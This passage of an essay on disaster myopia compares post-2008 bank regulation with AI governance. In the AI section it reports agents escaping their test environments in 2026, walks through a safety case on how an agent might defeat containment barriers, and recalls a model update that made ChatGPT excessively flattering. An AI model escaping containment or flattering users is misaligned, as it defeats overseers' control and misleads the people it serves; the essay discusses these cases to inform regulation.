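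Herring points out in *Countercyclical Provisions, a Partial Answer to Disaster Myopia* that stress tests generally can't model feedback credibly, such as one bank's sales lowering the value of another's assets, and that they typically cover only banks. The Bank of England tried to address both problems in an exercise it finished in 2024. It asked roughly 50 banks, insurers and funds what they would do in a market shock, then told them how the others' responses would worsen the shock and asked again. Some funds had been counting on loans that the banks said they would refuse.

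A third weakness is that stress tests depend on regulators choosing the right disaster. The Fed's severe scenarios for 2021 and 2022 assumed very low interest rates, but in 2022 the Fed raised its own rate from near zero to more than 4%.

### Building reserves in good times

According to the Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), the buffer's main purpose is to keep banks able to lend in a slump, and restraining the boom is a welcome side effect.

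Suppose lending in a country equals 158% of GDP, and its long-run trend is 150%. The gap is 8 percentage points. Between gaps of 2 and 10 points, the standard formula, as the Bundesbank's *Guide for the countercyclical capital buffer in Germany* writes it, is:

buffer = 0.3125 × gap − 0.625

The guide therefore gives a buffer of 1.875%. A bank with 400 billion of risk-weighted assets and only domestic borrowers would need another 7.5 billion of capital. If 40% of its lending were in a country with no buffer, its rate would be the weighted average, 0.6 × 1.875% = 1.125%, and it would need 4.5 billion instead.

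Authorities give banks up to 12 months' notice of an increase in the countercyclical buffer, while a cut takes effect at once, according to the FSI's *The capital buffers in Basel III* (2019). A bank that falls short can keep lending but must limit dividends, share buybacks and bonuses, and the limits tighten as its capital falls. Under the Basel Committee's *Buffers above the regulatory minimum*, a bank subject only to the standard 2.5% buffer above the minimum must keep 80% of its earnings when its capital is between 5.125% and 5.75% of risk-weighted assets.

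The formula left many countries with no buffer to release in 2020. Instead of waiting for a boom, some authorities have since set a "positive neutral" rate, which requires banks to hold a buffer even when risk is ordinary. Funcas' *Countercyclical capital in Spanish banks* (2024) lists 14 European countries with a buffer in place. Spain's neutral rate is 1%, whereas the standard formula would still have given zero in early 2025, when the Banco de España (2025) put the country's credit gap at −4.6 points. A neutral rate makes inaction bias less harmful because an official who does nothing leaves the buffer in place.

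### Returning losses to those who took the risk

Deferral means a bank holds back part of a bonus for several years and can cancel it if losses appear. Clawback lets the bank recover money it has already paid. In Britain, a bank had to defer at least 40% of a large bonus and 60% of a very large one.

Deferring pay changes executives' incentives only if the bank or a regulator actually cancels awards when things go wrong. Bear Stearns made its executives wait for their share awards, and they still had plenty to gain from a high share price. Herring wrote after a 2017 conference that the effectiveness of deferral and clawback "remains uncertain". American regulators never finished the main pay rule that Congress ordered in 2010, despite proposing versions in 2011 and 2016.

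Loss-absorbing debt makes a bank's lenders, rather than taxpayers, bear losses that exceed its capital. Suppose a bank has 40 billion of capital and 40 billion of this debt, and it loses 50 billion. The loss wipes out the shareholders and 10 billion of the debt. The authorities turn the other 30 billion into shares, which gives the bank new capital without using taxpayers' money. Lenders who know this can happen should charge a reckless bank more to borrow.

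Investors also have to believe that the authorities will convert their debt into shares when a bank fails. When Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, the Swiss authorities could have done this with its loss-absorbing debt. They feared that doing so would spread the crisis, so they arranged a sale to its rival UBS, with public guarantees. Some investors did lose money, because the authorities wrote off about 16 billion francs of a riskier kind of bond, but the authorities did not use the reform's main mechanism.

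### Charging for harm to others

Regulators score the largest banks on their size, complexity, links to other firms, cross-border activity and how hard they would be to replace. The higher a bank's score, the more extra capital it must hold. The reasoning is that if one bank's failure would do five times as much damage as another's, the first bank should be a fifth as likely to fail. If the other bank has a 1% chance of failing each year, the first should hold enough capital to bring its chance down to 0.2%.

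Under the earlier decision rule, a company ignores whatever share of the loss falls on others. The surcharge makes the company's owners put up more of their own money and gives them a reason to keep it smaller or simpler. Each percentage point of surcharge requires the bank in the example above to hold an extra 4 billion in capital.

However, the score doesn't account for how similar banks' investments are. Two medium-sized banks that split their money between the same two markets would fail together, and neither would pay a surcharge.

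### Giving somebody the whole system to watch

Britain gave responsibility for macroprudential policy to the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), part of the Bank of England. The FPC sets the countercyclical buffer and can direct regulators to use certain other tools. It can also make recommendations, which regulators must either follow or publicly explain rejecting. In 2014 it recommended that lenders limit loans of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income to 15% of their new mortgages.

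The American equivalent, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), is much weaker. The Treasury secretary chairs it, it has ten voting members from separate agencies, and it can't set the buffer. Edge and Liang found that countries with roughly this kind of committee were the least likely to use a buffer. The council's strongest power is to place nonbank companies under the Fed's supervision. It did this to the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife and to the lender GE Capital. A court overturned the MetLife decision, and the council had released the other three by the end of 2018.

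### What Spain's provisions achieved

The best evidence that reserves built in good times help in bad ones comes from a policy Spain introduced before the crisis. Banks normally take a charge against profit, called a provision, when a loan goes bad. From 2000, the Banco de España also required Spanish banks to make provisions when few loans were going bad, based on average losses over the previous lending cycle.

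Suppose a bank loses 1 billion a year on average, but only 0.2 billion in a good year. Each good year, it puts the 0.8 billion difference into a fund, which holds 4 billion after five good years. If losses then rise to 3 billion a year, the bank charges 1 billion a year against profit and takes the other 2 billion from the fund, so the fund lasts two years. If losses rise to 5 billion, the fund is empty after one year.

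Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2012), in *Macroprudential policy, countercyclical bank capital buffers and credit supply*, measured the effect with Spain's register of business loans, which covered more than 100,000 firms and 175 banks. They compared loans to the same firm, at the same time, from banks that the rules affected differently, so that differences between the customers of cautious and reckless banks would not distort the result.

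When the rule came in, banks that had to set aside more money cut their lending to a given firm more than other banks did. The firms mostly found funding elsewhere, and their total credit recovered within three quarters. Jiménez and colleagues found no effect on the firms' employment or survival.

After the crisis struck in 2008, firms could no longer switch lenders so easily. In the 2017 version of their study, Jiménez and colleagues estimate that an extra percentage point of buffer meant 9 points more credit for firms, 6 points more employment and a 1-point higher chance of survival. The buffer therefore helped borrowers in the slump, after doing them little harm in the boom. Well-provisioned banks did ask for more collateral and lend for shorter periods, perhaps to offset the risk of lending more.

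These figures compare firms with each other, so they don't show that one more point for every bank would raise a country's total lending by 9%. Banks that the rule hardly affected, and lenders it didn't cover, also took on some of the business. Two of the four researchers worked at the central bank that had designed the policy, although comparing loans to the same firm left them limited room to interpret the results in the policy's favour.

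The provisions didn't save Spain's banks. Credit grew enormously until 2008, and in 2012 the government had to ask its European partners for rescue funds, of which it used about €41 billion. Herring, who helped to develop the theory of disaster myopia, calls the provisions a partial answer. He thinks they reduced the damage but could not have allowed for its scale, because the Banco de España had calibrated them to a single past cycle, which is too little data to estimate an average reliably.

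Supervisors have little influence over a bank while its profits are high and a great deal once it is in trouble, which is when it can least afford to build reserves. An automatic rule with a published formula spares them from having to argue with a profitable bank. It is less certain that investors would accept a bank running down its reserves just as losses were rising.

Under Spain's dynamic provisioning rule, provisions at listed banks averaged 406% of their bad loans by the end of 2004, according to BBVA's *Dynamic provisioning* (2011), and people regarded this as excessive. Accounting bodies complained that the rule smoothed profits artificially, and Spanish banks complained that foreign competitors didn't have to follow it. In 2005, three years before the banks needed the money, the Banco de España changed the formula, which modestly loosened the requirement for most of them.

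### What 2020 does and doesn't show

The pandemic was the first worldwide shock to banks after the reforms. Banks entered it with far more capital than they had in 2007, kept lending and mostly stayed sound. The worst panic of March 2020 was in the market for US government debt and among money market funds.

Governments also stopped most of the losses from reaching the banks. They paid the wages of workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs and guaranteed loans to businesses, while central banks bought bonds on a huge scale. Regulators relaxed capital requirements that Funcas (2020) put at €58 billion for Spanish banks, and European authorities eased the rules on recognising bad loans. Banks with much thinner capital might have survived the same year with the same help, so the banks' survival doesn't prove that the reforms worked.

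Evidence that the buffers work is also limited. According to MLex's *Countercyclical capital buffers are useful tool for stability, Basel Committee says* (2024), authorities that had a releasable buffer found it helpful during the Covid shutdown, but they were judging their own policy. The Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026) acknowledges a concern that banks in some countries may be reluctant to use a buffer under stress unless an authority explicitly releases it. A buffer that banks are reluctant to use still protects their creditors but does much less for borrowers.

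### The 2018 law and Silicon Valley Bank

In 2018, with support from both parties, Congress raised the threshold at which American banks automatically faced stricter supervision, from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. The Fed kept the power to apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion, but in 2019 it loosened many of those rules. Smith, Masters and colleagues describe the result as lighter oversight for all but the biggest lenders. The reasoning was that medium-sized banks didn't endanger the system and were spending too much on compliance.

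Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion of assets in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. It put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the insured limit, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money before others did. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank's managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. California's regulator closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

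SVB did not yet have to take the Fed's stress test, but according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, it failed its own test of whether it could meet withdrawals. It also removed its protection against rising interest rates and changed the assumptions in its models so that the risks looked smaller. Managers' pay gave them little reason to act differently. Fortune (2023) reports that the Fed criticised the bank for tying executives' pay too closely to short-term profit and the share price.

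Supervisors had seen many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems before it failed. The Federal Reserve (2023) counted 31 open warnings about the bank's safety at the time of its failure, triple the average for similar banks. Examiners noted weaknesses in how it handled interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but issued no formal finding until November 2022, and the bank failed before they could lower its rating. The Fed's reviewers thought supervisors had spent too long collecting evidence and seeking consensus. They partly blamed a policy, introduced with the looser rules, of reducing the burden on banks and asking supervisors for more proof.

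The reviewers were more cautious about the rules, writing that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", though SVB would probably have been more resilient. But they estimated that under the old rules SVB would have held about 9% less cash and easily sold assets than required in December 2022, so somebody would have had to act at least three months earlier.

Others interpret Silicon Valley Bank's failure differently. The Fed's inspector general examined it separately. *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023), an analysis by the law firm Davis Polk, argues that he mostly didn't blame the looser rules, except for the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion of assets. The American Action Forum, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, points to inflation and rising interest rates. But banks are supposed to prepare for changes in interest rates, and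 most of SVB's competitors survived the same increases.

Michelle Bowman, who became the Fed's vice chair for supervision in 2025, draws almost the opposite lesson from the first review. She has said that supervisors were "distracted" by matters not directly related to financial risk, according to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. The Fed hired a consulting firm, Starling Trust Sciences, to review the failures again. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* explains that the Fed's own staff did the earlier review quickly and with a limited scope, which is a fair criticism.

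In a June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators objected that Starling appeared to have close ties to Randal Quarles, who had designed the 2019 changes. Bowman had voted for those changes as a Fed governor, so neither she nor the firm looks like a neutral judge of them. A second letter, in July, mentioned reports that Starling had asked for two extensions.

Whatever its cause, SVB's failure damaged the main argument for the 2018 law. Congress had assumed that banks of this size could fail without endangering the system, but two days after SVB closed, the government used an emergency exception for systemic risk to protect all depositors at SVB and the even smaller Signature Bank.

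### The loosening of 2025 and 2026

Britain first loosened its rules on bankers' pay. In 2023 regulators abolished a cap, inherited from the European Union, that had limited bonuses to twice a banker's salary. They had a good argument, because banks had responded to the cap by raising salaries, which they can't cancel or claw back after a loss. In October 2025 the regulators also cut the deferral period for the most senior managers' bonuses from seven years to four and let them receive part of the money sooner. They wanted to help Britain compete with other financial centres for staff, but they kept the rules on clawing back bonuses.

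In December 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) lowered its benchmark for the banking system's Tier 1 capital requirements from 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets. It said that some banks had become less important to the system and that regulators now measured risk better. It also expected that lower requirements would support lending and growth.

American regulators relaxed the leverage ratio for the largest banks, effective April 2026. This rule compares capital with total assets, regardless of their risk, as a backstop in case the risk weights are wrong. The regulators argued that it had become the main constraint on some banks and discouraged them from trading in safe government debt. They estimated that the change would reduce the capital required of the parent companies by less than 2%, though their banking subsidiaries could hold over $200 billion less capital.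 Michael Barr, who had led the Fed's first review of SVB, voted against the proposal.

The Fed also proposed publishing its stress-test models and scenarios for comment in advance. Banks had complained for years that a secret model could change their capital requirements without explanation. But a bank that knows the models and scenarios in advance can arrange its assets to pass, and if all banks do this, they will hold similar assets. Bowman told supervisors to concentrate on material financial risks and planned to cut the Fed's supervisory staff by about 30% by the end of 2026.

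### Where the risk went

Stricter rules for banks also give borrowers and investors a reason to do business elsewhere. Investment funds, insurers and other nonbank firms now hold about half of the world's financial assets. Nonbank lenders made about two thirds of American mortgages in 2022, according to FSOC. Private credit funds, which lend directly to companies, have grown from almost nothing before 2008 to well over a trillion dollars.

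Regulation probably explains only part of this growth, since low interest rates and better technology also helped. Moving risk out of banks can make the system safer. A pension fund that has agreed to lock up its money for ten years can't start a run the way a depositor can. But American banks have lent more than $1 trillion to financial firms that aren't banks, so losses at those firms could spread back to the banks.

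Banks can also pass on the risk while keeping the loan. Aldasoro, Barth and colleagues (2026) found in *Banks and capital requirements* that when a country raised its countercyclical buffer, banks bought significantly more insurance against default on loans to firms there. The insurance reduces the capital banks need, but whether it reduces the risk to the system depends on who sold it. In 2008, AIG had sold much of this insurance and couldn't pay.

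Supervisors know much less about nonbank financial firms than about banks. In December 2025 the Bank of England began testing how private credit and private equity funds would behave in a severe downturn, which should help. The US Financial Stability Oversight Council has had the power to place nonbank firms under Federal Reserve supervision since 2010, but has left it unused for most of that time.

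### Renewed neglect or a correction

Some of the post-2008 rules may have been too strict. Suppose a crisis costs half a year's GDP, and requiring banks to hold one more percentage point of capital costs the economy 0.03% of GDP a year through more expensive loans. If the extra point lowers the yearly chance of a crisis by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 0.05% of GDP a year on average and is worth requiring. When banks already hold a lot of capital, the next point might lower the chance by only 0.03 percentage points and save 0.015%, so regulators should drop that requirement. Critics and defenders of the rules can both accept this arithmetic but disagree about how much the extra capital lowers the chance of a crisis, which nobody can observe.

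The theory of disaster myopia predicts that authorities will loosen rules after a long calm, and they have. But officials who had learned that the rules were too burdensome would loosen them at about the same time, so the timing doesn't show whether myopia is the cause. The reasons officials give are better evidence. An argument that a rule has a harmful side effect, like those made against the bonus cap and the leverage ratio, would be just as good the day after a crisis. An appeal to growth or to competition with New York would not be, because every country can make the same appeal, and if they all acted on it, each would end up with weaker rules and no advantage.

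The changes also differ in how easily authorities can reverse them. The FPC can raise its capital benchmark again if it sees trouble coming. The cuts to supervision worry me more than the lower benchmark does, because they make authorities less likely to see the trouble.

Fewer examiners with a narrower brief may well waste less time on paperwork, as Bowman expects. But SVB's supervisors acted too late even though they had found the bank's central weakness, and the Fed's first reviewers partly blamed the delay on an earlier effort to reduce the burden on banks.

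## What finance's tools can do for AI and where the comparison fails

Regulators are already trying some of finance's tools on AI. A few work with small changes, because AI companies have the same reasons as banks to neglect rare losses and losses that fall on others. Other tools depend on features of finance that AI lacks, such as losses that anyone can measure in money.

| Measure for AI | Closest counterpart in finance | Cause of neglect it acts on |
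|---|---|---|
| EU duties for the most capable models | Supervision of single banks | Developers overlook rare, severe harms |
| Audits and embedded evaluators | Auditors and resident bank examiners | Outsiders can't see the risk |
| Safety cases | Stress tests | Rare losses drop out of judgement |
| Liability and compulsory insurance | Capital and loss-absorbing debt | Other people bear the losses |
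| Simulation of AI agents | System-wide stress tests | Nobody sees how firms' choices combine |
| Market-wide halts | Circuit breakers | None, but they limit the damage |

### A general method

Each of these measures deals with part of the problem. IRGC's *Guidelines for the Governance of Systemic Risks* (2018), from the International Risk Governance Center in Lausanne, describe a method for the whole of it. Suppose a group of hospitals uses an AI model to decide which patients doctors see first. Following the guidelines' seven steps, it would:

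1. map the system around it, including other hospitals and ambulance services that rely on the same model;
2. develop scenarios, such as the model misjudging heart attacks everywhere for a day;
3. set goals and decide how much risk it can tolerate;
4. work out strategies with the others affected, such as keeping a second model ready;
5. look for obstacles, such as nurses who have never sorted patients without AI;
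6. choose a strategy, test it and put it into practice;
7. monitor the results and revise the plan.

One person, whom the IRGC calls a "navigator", runs the process and brings the parties together. The IRGC also gives a reason besides forgetting for why people neglect systemic risks. People learn by trial and error, but in a system with a tipping point, a mistake can appear to work until the system collapses. For example, a fishing fleet can land full catches for years before the stock fails.

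The method is sensible but hard to evaluate, because when a collapse doesn't happen, there is little evidence of what prevented it. It also addresses single organisations, and a hospital can't complete the first step alone because only other hospitals or the developer can say who else uses the model.

### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. *Article 51*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, gives the test for identifying these models. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

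A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that training adjusts) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. With 15 trillion tokens, a model with 400 billion parameters needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold, while one with 70 billion parameters needs about 6.3 × 10^24, which is below it.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the amount needed had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 operations today would take an eighth as many in two years. The Commission therefore has to update the threshold when necessary, and it can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

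The duties themselves are in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. A developer has to:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the whole Union;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

Developers can show they comply by following a Code of Practice, which experts drew up in 2025. The Code names four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Negotiators had argued over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to risks such as discrimination, and Hacker and colleagues call the outcome a compromise. Developers still have to consider fundamental rights when they look for other risks, but Hacker and colleagues doubt they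 will in practice.

According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code also requires developers to assign four responsibilities within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and checking that the management works. Developers must give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. Banks have similar arrangements, which work only if senior managers listen. Lehman Brothers moved its chief risk officer to another job in 2007 after she objected to some of its riskier business.

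These duties directly counter disaster myopia, because a developer has to look for rare, severe harms whether or not its managers expect them. They also apply to every developer that sells in the EU, so a careful company has less reason to fear that a rival will skip the tests. However, developers largely set their own criteria for acceptable risk, which is the third step of the IRGC's method, and competition gives them a reason to make those criteria lenient.

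### Enforcement since August 2026

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* puts the maximum fine for inadequate precautions at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

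A fine can change a decision even if the developer thinks a disaster is unlikely. In the earlier example of the decision rule, a company expected to gain 100 million from a dangerous product and to lose only 32 million. Suppose it has a turnover of 50 billion, and skipping the required tests brings a 10% chance of the maximum fine, 1.5 billion, within a year. The expected fine is 150 million, so skipping the tests no longer pays. But a company that performs the tests, judges the remaining risk acceptable and releases the product pays no fine, even though others would still bear most of the loss from a disaster.

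The Commission has started by requesting information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests from late August. In one, the Commission asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate a model itself.

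On 6 November the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the agents that had escaped from their test environments, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a Portuguese news report, she said that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

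It is too early to tell whether the duties make models safer. They have already given the Commission a legal right to answers, which American officials do not have under the White House accord. But in November the Commission was still requesting basic facts, which shows how far it is from the position of a bank supervisor.

### Judging models one at a time

To correct the Act's focus on the capabilities of single models, Hacker and colleagues propose four changes:

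- define systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models;
- state separately which developers have extra duties;
- drop the requirement that a risk must affect the Union market;
- assess AI models and online platforms together where companies combine them.

The second change would make the law describe its exemptions more accurately. Lawmakers may have good reasons to exempt small companies or older models, such as sparing developers costs they can't afford. But the Act currently presents that choice as a finding that the exempt models pose no systemic risk. That finding could be wrong, since the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example could run the credit decisions of 500 banks, while the larger one has a few hundred users.

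The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, instead applies its strictest duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so reach matters more than technical sophistication. Hacker and colleagues think this law identifies systemic risk better than the newer AI Act does. They also want regulators to examine how dangers from models and platforms combine. Their example is Grok, xAI's model, which produced sexual images of people without their consent on the social network X. Testing the model would show that it can make such images, and reviewing the platform would show how posts spread, but the harm came from the two together.

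A better definition would not be enough to detect monoculture, though. Suppose three developers each supply a third of Europe's banks, and their models misjudge the same borrowers because they learned from similar data. Each developer could assess its own model carefully and find an ordinary error rate. To find the shared mistakes, someone would have to give all three models the same cases and compare the results. The Commission's power to evaluate models might allow this, and using it this way would bring the Act closer to macroprudential supervision than rewording the definition would.

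### Audits, embedded evaluators and safety cases

A regulator that can't examine every developer can rely on others to do it. Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of frontier AI developers, and the White House accord also includes audits. An auditor compares what a company does with what it has promised or what the law requires. Audits inform outsiders only if the auditor will report bad news about the company paying it. Rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before 2008, because they were paid by the banks whose securities they graded.

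An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it matters who pays auditors. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 factories. For about half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. AI regulators could easily assign and pay auditors in the same way, but checking the auditors' findings would be harder because the danger of an AI model can't be measured the way pollution can.

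Evaluators who work inside a developer, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised, can see models before release, which matters because the break-ins of 2026 happened during testing. Bank supervisors have long had examiners inside the largest banks, with mixed results. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on derivatives trades run from London, although one regulator had about 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had withheld information about the trades from the examiners. AI evaluators would need guaranteed access to data and some way to stop dangerous work. If these powers depend on the company's permission, the company can withdraw them when the evaluators become inconvenient.

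OpenAI has proposed safety cases as a condition for training. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, a developer might claim that an AI agent can't leave its test environment because it would have to defeat three barriers, each of which fails once in 100 attempts. If the barriers fail independently, all three fail once in a million attempts. But if an agent clever enough to defeat one barrier can defeat them all, all three fail once in 100 attempts. A reviewer would therefore focus on whether the barriers fail independently.

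Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988 killed 167 people. But preparing a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers because the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

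Requiring a regulator to approve the safety case before training begins also counters inaction bias. If the regulator does nothing, the model stays untrained, so the developer has to produce the evidence. But a timid regulator can block useful models indefinitely. A safety case also normally covers one developer's system, so it would not show how that system behaves among thousands of others.

### Liability and insurance

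Liability acts on incentives more directly than any of these measures, since it raises the share of the loss that a company expects to pay. But a court can't collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or destroys the legal system. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes collecting them earlier, through punitive damages for near misses. If an AI system caused a limited harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, its developer would pay for the risk of catastrophe in addition to compensating for the actual harm.

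Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with 10 trillion in damage, so the expected loss is 1 billion. It also has a 1% chance of a near miss that causes 20 million in damage. Ordinary damages for the near miss would cost the developer only 200,000 on average. To make the developer expect to pay the full 1 billion, a court would have to add about 100 billion in punitive damages whenever a near miss occurred (1 billion divided by 1%).

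If the developer is worth only 10 billion, it can't pay more than that, so its expected cost is at most 100 million, a tenth of the expected harm. Weil would therefore require developers to carry insurance that grows with the harm they could cause. The insurer would charge for the full risk in advance and would have a reason to inspect the developer and demand precautions.

Some evidence suggests that compulsory insurance works for ordinary hazards. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) studied underground fuel tanks in the United States. When Michigan moved tank owners from a public fund to private insurance with risk-based prices, leaks fell by more than 20% compared with Illinois, which kept its fund. But insurers knew how often different kinds of tank leaked, and nobody knows how often AI causes catastrophes. Insurers worldwide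 pay somewhat more than $100 billion a year for natural disasters, so a single policy on that scale would be extremely hard to place.

Weil's proposal also needs changes to the law. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said they should rarely exceed nine times the ordinary damages, whereas in the example they would be 5,000 times the ordinary damages. Its conflict with incident reporting may be a bigger problem. The EU needs developers to report near misses, but a developer that could lose 100 billion by reporting one has a strong reason to hide it.

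In finance, Cecchetti and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which AI suppliers would have to keep some of their own money at risk, as hedge fund managers often do. They add that the law must first make clear who is responsible when AI contributes to a harm. They also warn that insurers might sell so much protection against AI risks that the danger builds up among them. AIG took on a similar danger before 2008 by selling protection on mortgage securities. Liability works best when a court can trace the harm to a company, so it would do little when a hundred firms fail together because each made a sensible choice to use the same model.

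### Simulating and halting AI traders

Simulation is the measure that deals most directly with interaction. In *Project Logos* (2026), researchers from the Bank for International Settlements (which serves central banks), the Bank of England and the German Bundesbank are building an artificial market in which language models act as portfolio managers. They will compare the models' decisions with those of simple rule-based investors under controlled conditions, and look for what makes the decisions more or less alike.

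Suppose 20 funds each use an AI model that sells on 30% of days with bad news. If the models decide independently, 15 or more funds will sell together on about one in 23,000 of those days. If the models all decide identically, all 20 will sell together on 30% of them. Testing one fund can't distinguish these cases, because each fund sells equally often in both. A simulation could show where real models lie between these extremes, and whether different instructions or suppliers would make their decisions less alike.

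BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026. Even good results could soon be out of date, because developers replace their models and firms adapt them privately. A simulation also does not change firms' incentives.

Central banks could use such simulations to decide whether markets need emergency limits on trading. In *Agents of change*, a speech in June, Breeden (2026) raised market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches as an option to explore. These would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Cecchetti and colleagues also think authorities may have to extend circuit breakers to more markets and let them trigger more often.

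American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%. At 20% they close for the day. In the flash crash of May 2010, an automatic five-second pause in futures trading came just before prices began to recover. But traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it. In January 2016 China introduced circuit breakers at falls of 5% and 7%. They closed the market early twice in four days, and regulators suspended them that week.

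A halt would give people time to find out whether the models were wrong. Halts work in share trading because investors can usually wait 15 minutes. Hospitals and payment systems can't stop as easily, so they need a substitute that keeps running. Breeden mentioned Ukraine's 2022 "Power Banking" programme as a model for letting one bank take over another's basic functions.

### What finance has and AI lacks

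Finance has a common unit of loss. If a bank has 10 billion of capital, it can absorb 10 billion of losses, whether they come from mortgages, fraud or a cyberattack. This lets a regulator add up different risks and set one requirement for all of them. Within finance, the risks from AI fit this system fairly well. Cecchetti and colleagues think authorities can deal with much of this risk by adjusting existing capital and liquidity rules, for instance to allow for faster bank runs.

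Capital buffers and surcharges transfer badly to AI. Nobody knows how much money a developer should hold in reserve against damage to elections or the gradual loss of human influence, and more money would not repair either harm. Testing, audits and incident reports transfer better because they don't require anyone to add up different kinds of harm.

Finance also has long records of crises, and supervisors who can demand a bank's accounts. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, is only starting to assemble similar information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Office presented an overview of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to an advisory body in November. Cecchetti and colleagues want supervisors to build their own AI tools, and European countries to share the cost. They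 fear that authorities would otherwise depend on companies' assurances, as happened with complex derivatives before 2007.

If depositors flee a sound bank because they expect others to, a central bank can also lend it cash until they calm down. The central bank can create as much of its own currency as it needs, so the promise of a loan may be enough to stop the run. No institution can supply accuracy to a faulty AI model in the same way. The nearest equivalent is to go back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. But a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded to their own computers.

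Some harms from AI may be irreversible. A government can put new capital into a failed bank over a weekend, though the lost jobs take longer to return. The IRGC gives the Aral Sea in Central Asia as an example of a system that did not recover even after the cause of the damage had gone. Irrigation projects diverted its rivers, and by 2007 it had shrunk to a tenth of its original size. A society that had handed its institutions to AI might also be unable to recover, if the people who knew how to run them had retired and nobody had the power to take them back. Nobody knows how likely this is, but finance's usual method of repairing the system after it breaks would not work in that case.

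Competition between states makes it harder to agree on common rules, though banking regulators have had some success. In 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on minimum capital for banks and signalled that foreign banks in their markets would have to comply, and an international agreement followed in 1988. The EU could make a similar threat, because it can keep AI models off its market. But governments also see AI as a source of military power, and may accept more risk to stay ahead. The European Systemic Risk Board also worries about depending on foreign developers, and PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026) reports that the board called on the EU to expand its own AI capacity. That might make Europe less dependent, but it would also add competitors.

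### Few developers and traceable chips

AI should be easier to supervise than banking in one respect, because only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, while thousands of banks and funds can take dangerous positions. Six of these AI companies signed the White House accord, including one that mainly makes chips.

Frontier AI developers' most important input is easy to trace. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which governments can count and withhold. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Money is much harder to trace, because a trader can build up a large exposure with a few contracts and no visible equipment.

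This advantage applies mainly to developing models, and it may not last. Breeden said that open models, which anyone can download, might be only four to eight months behind the most advanced closed ones. A regulator that controls a dangerous capability through a few developers might therefore have less than a year to prepare everyone else. Regulators also learn little from counting chips about how thousands of firms will use a finished model, and the harms that most resemble a financial crisis arise from that use.

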